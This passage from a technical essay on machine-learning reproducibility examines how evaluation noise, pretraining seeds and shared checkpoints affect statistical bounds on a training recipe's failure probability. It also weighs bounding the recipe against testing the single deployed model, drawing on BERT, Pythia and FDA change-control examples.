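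Evaluation noise affects pass-or-fail verdicts most when many runs score near the threshold. With 500 test examples, as in Choi and colleagues, a model with a true accuracy of 0.71 would score below 0.70 on about 30% of test sets. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning, using 30 runs of an agent that searches small mazes for a ball. The agent chooses its moves partly at random, so its score varies even on the same maps. This noise explained 16% of the variance in final success rates, but 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. Repeating the evaluation changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs.

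### Dividing a budget between runs and test examples

More test examples can't replace more runs, as *The FID Lottery* showed for image generators. More runs, for their part, can't reveal that a test set is unusually hard or easy, because that shifts all the scores together. Let T be the variance in difficulty between examples, measured by the share of runs that get each one right, and let R be the average variance of a single example's result from run to run. The recipe's average score then has a variance of approximately

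V/n + T/m + R/(nm)

Reveron-Fonseca uses a more detailed version of this formula, with maps in place of examples. For an agent without memory, differences in difficulty among the 64 test maps accounted for almost 90% of the uncertainty in the average of 30 runs. Estimating this agent's success on new maps to within five percentage points would have required more maps, no matter how many runs were averaged.

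The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. If a run costs c and a labeled test example costs d, and the small last term can be ignored, the best estimate of the average comes from dividing the money between runs and examples in the ratio

√(V·c) : √(T·d)

Suppose a run costs $20, an example costs $1, and the budget is $2,000. The recipe has a mean accuracy of 0.70 and a true SD of 0.05, with T = 0.09 and R = 0.12. The last column gives the lowest quantile that the worst run bounds with 95% confidence.

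| Runs | Test examples | Standard error of the average | Expected measured SD | Quantile that the worst run bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,900 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 45% |
| 43 | 1,140 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 7% |
| 59 | 820 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 5% |
| 90 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 3% |

For estimating the average, 43 runs are best, but 59 are nearly as good and also give a 95/95 bound. Someone who cares about the tail should therefore do as many runs as the bound requires and use the rest of the budget for examples. With only five runs, the tail remains almost unknown even with 1,900 examples.

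Gordy and Juneja worked out how best to divide a large simulation budget when estimating a tail probability. A budget eight times as large should go to about four times as many scenarios and twice as many simulations in each, because simulation noise causes a bias whose square falls as 1/N² with N simulations per scenario, while the sampling variance falls only as one over the number of scenarios. But their result assumes that the noise is independent across scenarios. All runs of a recipe usually share a test set, and the variance from its overall difficulty falls only as 1/m, where m is the number of test examples, so m should grow about as fast as the number of runs.

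A reasonable target is to keep the SD of the noise below a third of the real SD, which inflates the measured SD by at most 5%. This takes about 9R/V test examples. In the $2,000 example that is 432, so every option except the one with 200 test examples meets the target. Jordan's networks would take about 1.7 million ordinary CIFAR-10 photos because their real spread is only 0.033 points, but few people need to measure a spread that small.

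## Which runs a bound covers, and whether to test the deployed model instead

All the methods so far assume that the runs are independent draws from the distribution of interest. If the runs come from a different distribution, the bound doesn't apply, even if the calculation is correct. People also disagree about whether a bound on the training recipe is needed, since someone who will use only one finished model can test that model instead.

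### Fine-tuning runs that share a checkpoint

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, always starting from the weights Google released. Anyone who fine-tunes those weights in the same way draws from the same distribution, so a bound from the 100 runs applies to their runs too. But a company that first pretrains its own BERT also draws a new *checkpoint* (a saved set of weights). The 100 runs share one checkpoint, so they can't show how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

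Sellam and colleagues took 25 checkpoints pretrained with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI. On the HANS cases where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails, two models from the same checkpoint gave the same answer 88% of the time, compared with 82% for two models from different checkpoints. Accuracy on these cases varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

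The effect can be much larger. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about the relative positions of cities. The models differed only in their seed, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the shifted test mixed the two. Accuracy on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

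They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with a different order of the training examples each time:

| Pretrained model | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| B | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| D | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| E | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| F | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| G | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |

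Someone who had only model B's 14 consistent runs would conclude that the recipe is reliable, and someone who had only model G's 14 consistent runs would conclude that it never works.

This is an artificial task, but pretrained language models also vary with the seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M, a small public language model, that differed only in their pretraining seed. Their accuracy on questions that require combining two learned facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

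### How many independent runs a nested set is worth

Suppose we pretrain *a* checkpoints and fine-tune each one *b* times. The score of the j-th fine-tuning of checkpoint i is

Sᵢⱼ = μ + Aᵢ + Bᵢⱼ

Here μ is the recipe's average score, Aᵢ is the effect of the checkpoint, with variance σ_P², and Bᵢⱼ is the effect of the fine-tuning run, with variance σ_F². If all these effects are independent, the average of the ab scores has the variance

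σ_P²/a + σ_F²/(ab)

More fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term. Let σ² be the total variance, σ_P² + σ_F², and let ρ be the checkpoint's share of it, σ_P²/σ². The variance of the average is then

(σ²/(ab)) · [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent runs has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

n_eff = ab / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

ρ is 0 when the checkpoint makes no difference, so every run counts as an independent sample, and 1 when the checkpoint fully determines the result, so the effective sample size is the number of checkpoints.

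In a larger experiment, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen checkpoints ten times each and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. With that value of ρ, fine-tuning five checkpoints ten times each gives as much information as 50/(1 + 9 × 0.736), or 6.6, independent runs. Even unlimited fine-tuning of the five would give only as much as 5/0.736, or 6.8, runs, so fine-tuning seven checkpoints once each would be better. For the seven models in the table, the pretraining seed's share is 89.9%, but this figure is inflated because the researchers picked those models to cover the whole range of results.

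For BERT, the share depends on the test. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT-large and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. For each test they report an F statistic, which compares the variance between checkpoints with the variance among runs fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. With 20 fine-tunings per checkpoint, we can estimate ρ as (F − 1)/(F + 19).

| Test | F | Estimated ρ | Independent runs that the 100 are worth |
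|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 1.71 | 0.03 | 61 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.16 | 24 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 0.36 | 13 |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 0.49 | 10 |
| MNLI with spelling errors | 25.11 | 0.55 | 9 |

The ordinary test would have suggested that the checkpoint hardly matters. The estimates are rough because five checkpoints are too few to show precisely how much checkpoints vary. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for ρ on HANS is 0.03 to 0.67, so the 100 runs could be equivalent to anywhere from 7 to 61 independent runs.

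The effective number applies to the average score, and a nested set can be even less informative about the low tail. Suppose one pretraining run in five produces a checkpoint like F or G, from which every fine-tuning run fails. A set of five checkpoints will include none of these 33% of the time, no matter how many times we fine-tune each one.

If 50 independent runs all pass, then with 95% confidence the probability β that a new pretraining followed by one fine-tuning fails is at most 6%. If the 50 runs come from five checkpoints, each fine-tuned ten times, the lowest limit that holds for every possible ρ is 45%, the same as for five independent runs. This is because a checkpoint is never more likely to pass all ten fine-tunings than to pass one, so the chance of 50 passes is at most (1 − β)⁵.

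### What varying only some of the randomness leaves out

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 seeds, holding the others fixed, in five tasks including image classification and BERT fine-tuning. Drawing new training and test sets from the available data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. Automatic searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much as the initial weights on average.

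The large effect of the data is partly test-set noise, because each draw also changed the test examples. In the three classification tasks checked, the variation was close to what a finite test set would produce alone. The result therefore doesn't show that new training data change a model more than new initial weights do. All five tasks also used ordinary test data, so the ranking may differ on shifted data.

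Holding one source of variation fixed gives the runs a correlation ρ, just as sharing a checkpoint does. The effective number of runs in a single group of b is b/(1 + (b − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. Bouthillier and colleagues confirmed that this limit can be very low. In the most favorable of their tasks, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights estimated average performance about as well as two runs that varied everything, including the search for settings.

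Varying everything except the search was much better. A hundred such runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 fully independent ones, depending on the task, and took 21 hours instead of 1,070. Changing the data order and the initial weights together takes no extra compute, so there is little reason to hold either fixed.

Whether to repeat the search for settings depends on how future users will train the model. If a hospital will retrain with the published settings, the bound should come from runs with those settings. If it will search for new settings each time, the search adds randomness that a bound from runs with fixed settings does not cover.

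Another way to save money is to start several runs from the same partly trained model, but Yang and Park's results suggest that this would miss much of the variation. They fine-tuned 266 of their models from the point in pretraining where each first reached a certain loss, in some cases after about a third of the usual training. The results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the fully pretrained models. Much of the outcome was therefore settled by that point, so runs that branched off from one of these partly trained models would probably share its strengths or defects.

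A developer also can't expect to keep a good result by reusing the initial weights. Yang and Park pretrained models with all 100 combinations of the initial weights and data orders from ten seeds. A seed's original performance was almost uncorrelated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02).

### Retraining on new data

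Using the same procedure on new data creates a new recipe, and its failure probability can be very different. Choi and colleagues took four recipes for detecting hallucinated answers to questions and retrained the same base models to detect hallucinations in dialogue and in summaries. They used 500 training examples and required a balanced accuracy of 0.70 each time.

| Base model | Failures on questions | Failures on dialogue | Failures on summaries |
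|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

Chance can't explain the change for BERT-base. With no failures in 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability on questions is at most 5%. If it were also 5% on summaries, five or more failures in 29 runs would happen only about 1% of the time, and 20 failures would be practically impossible.

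Besides using different data, the new runs trained for 75 steps instead of the original 120, which may account for some of the failures. BERT-base's median score on dialogue was 0.68, just below the 0.70 bar, so many of its 20 failures were probably near misses, and a lower bar might have made the contrast much smaller. Still, the original bound would have led a customer to expect nearly every run to reach 0.70, and most did not.

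### The case for testing the finished model

A deployer ships one model. If that model scores well on data like those it will be used on, its users aren't affected by whether other runs of the recipe would have failed. Testing it also takes far less training than bounding the recipe. Suppose the model gets 75% of 1,000 labeled examples right. The 95% lower confidence limit for its accuracy is then about 0.73, which exceeds a required accuracy of 0.70 after a single training run. Another 58 runs would mostly provide information about models that nobody will use.

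Bouthillier and colleagues note that their analysis of variation between runs doesn't apply to a ready-made model, such as one bought through an API, because only the test data can then vary. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a stress test result describes one checkpoint and not the method that produced it. They are cautioning researchers who compare methods, but a deployer wants to know about that checkpoint.

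This argument is right if the model will never change and the test set represents its use well. In that case, knowing the recipe's failure probability would add almost nothing.

### When testing one model is not enough

Many deployed models change. An organization may retrain its model whenever new data arrive, and a fine-tuning service trains a new model for each customer. Each training run is a new draw, so the first model's success is weak evidence about the next one. By the counting formula, one passing run shows only that the failure probability is at most 95%, at 95% confidence.

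Testing every retrained model is the obvious safeguard, and Choi and colleagues agree that a bound does not replace it. They worry that an automated pipeline may skip the test. If a recipe fails one time in five and nobody tests the models, one customer in five gets a failed model. With a bound on the failure probability, the service would at least know about this risk, although testing each model would remove most of it.

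The two approaches can be combined for medical devices. In the United States, the FDA can authorize a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. This lets the manufacturer make planned changes, such as retraining the model, without a new marketing submission, as long as they follow the plan and meet acceptance criteria set in advance. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that manufacturers record a change that misses the criteria and not implement it, but the FDA does not explicitly ask how often retraining fails. Choi and colleagues suggest adding a bound, set in advance, on how often a retrained model will miss the criteria.

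A second reply to the deployer is that labeled examples from the shifted setting may not exist, so a customer who supplies only training data may have no way to notice a failed run before using the model. Bounds have the same problem, because counting failures also requires a labeled test set. A bound helps such a customer only if someone else has suitable test data and the customer uses exactly the same recipe. The BERT-base runs show that a bound for the publisher's data may be badly wrong for the customer's.

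The failure probability is also useful when a test exists but is unreliable, because a model that passes is more likely to be bad if the recipe often fails. Suppose a test passes every good model and mistakenly passes 20% of the bad ones. Of the models that pass, 0.2% are bad if 1% of the recipe's runs are bad, and 17% are bad if half the runs are.

Deployers often train several models and keep the one that scores best, which biases that score upward. In the earlier case, with 300 test examples and a mean accuracy of 0.80, the best of five runs would score 0.833 on average, but its true accuracy would average only 0.816. Choi and colleagues recommend confirming the chosen model on data not used to choose it, which removes the bias.

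With that precaution, keeping the best of several runs is a good strategy. If each run fails independently with probability 20%, all five fail only 0.03% of the time. But runs fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are not independent draws from the full recipe, and with a checkpoint like G, all five would fail. Without labeled examples from the shifted setting, the deployer also has to choose by ordinary accuracy, which is often a poor guide to robustness.

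The failure probability also determines how many runs it takes to get a model that passes. Let β be the failure probability and E the average number of runs needed. The first run is always necessary, and with probability β it fails and we are back where we started, so

E = 1 + βE, which gives E = 1/(1 − β)

A recipe that fails 20% of the time takes 1.25 runs on average to produce a passing model, and one that fails half the time takes two. BERT-base on dialogue would take 3.2 at its observed failure rate. The formula assumes that the test is reliable and that repeated runs are independent. If every run starts from the same bad checkpoint, retrying the fine-tuning may never produce a passing model.

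These savings alone rarely justify measuring β precisely. Replacing a recipe that fails 20% of the time with one that fails 2% of the time saves 0.23 runs per model. If finding this out took 59 extra runs, the savings would offset them only after about 260 models. A better reason to do the extra runs is that an unnoticed failure can harm the people who rely on the model.

### What many runs cost

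A bound from 22 or 59 runs takes 22 or 59 times as much compute as one run but no additional labeled data, since every run can use the same training pool and test set. Choi and colleagues measured how long it took to fine-tune a model on 500 examples and evaluate it. For Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters, they trained only a small set of added weights.

| Base model | 1 run | 22 runs | 59 runs | 459 runs |
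|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.6 minutes | 58 minutes | 2.6 hours | 20 hours |

For fine-tuning on this scale, the computation required is a weak objection, because developers often use as much to find good settings. BERT's creators recommended trying 18 combinations of settings, which takes nearly as many runs as the smallest of these bounds requires. A publisher can also do the runs once for everyone who reuses the unchanged recipe. But each customer with new data needs a new set of runs, and larger training sets make every run longer.

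Full pretraining takes much more compute. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. Training 59 of them one after another on the same chips would take almost nine months, and BERT-base is a small model, with only 110 million parameters.

Even projects designed to study pretraining seeds therefore use small models and few runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds for each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs because of limited computing power, and three seeds for its most important configuration, a model with 3 billion parameters. Across those three seeds, which are far too few for a useful bound, the baseline's average score varied by only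 0.5 points, but its score on a grammar test varied by 1.6.

For most large models, then, the only affordable bound covers fine-tuning runs from an existing checkpoint. That is enough for users who will keep fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the same data. These users need a new set of runs when the developer replaces the checkpoint with a newly pretrained one.
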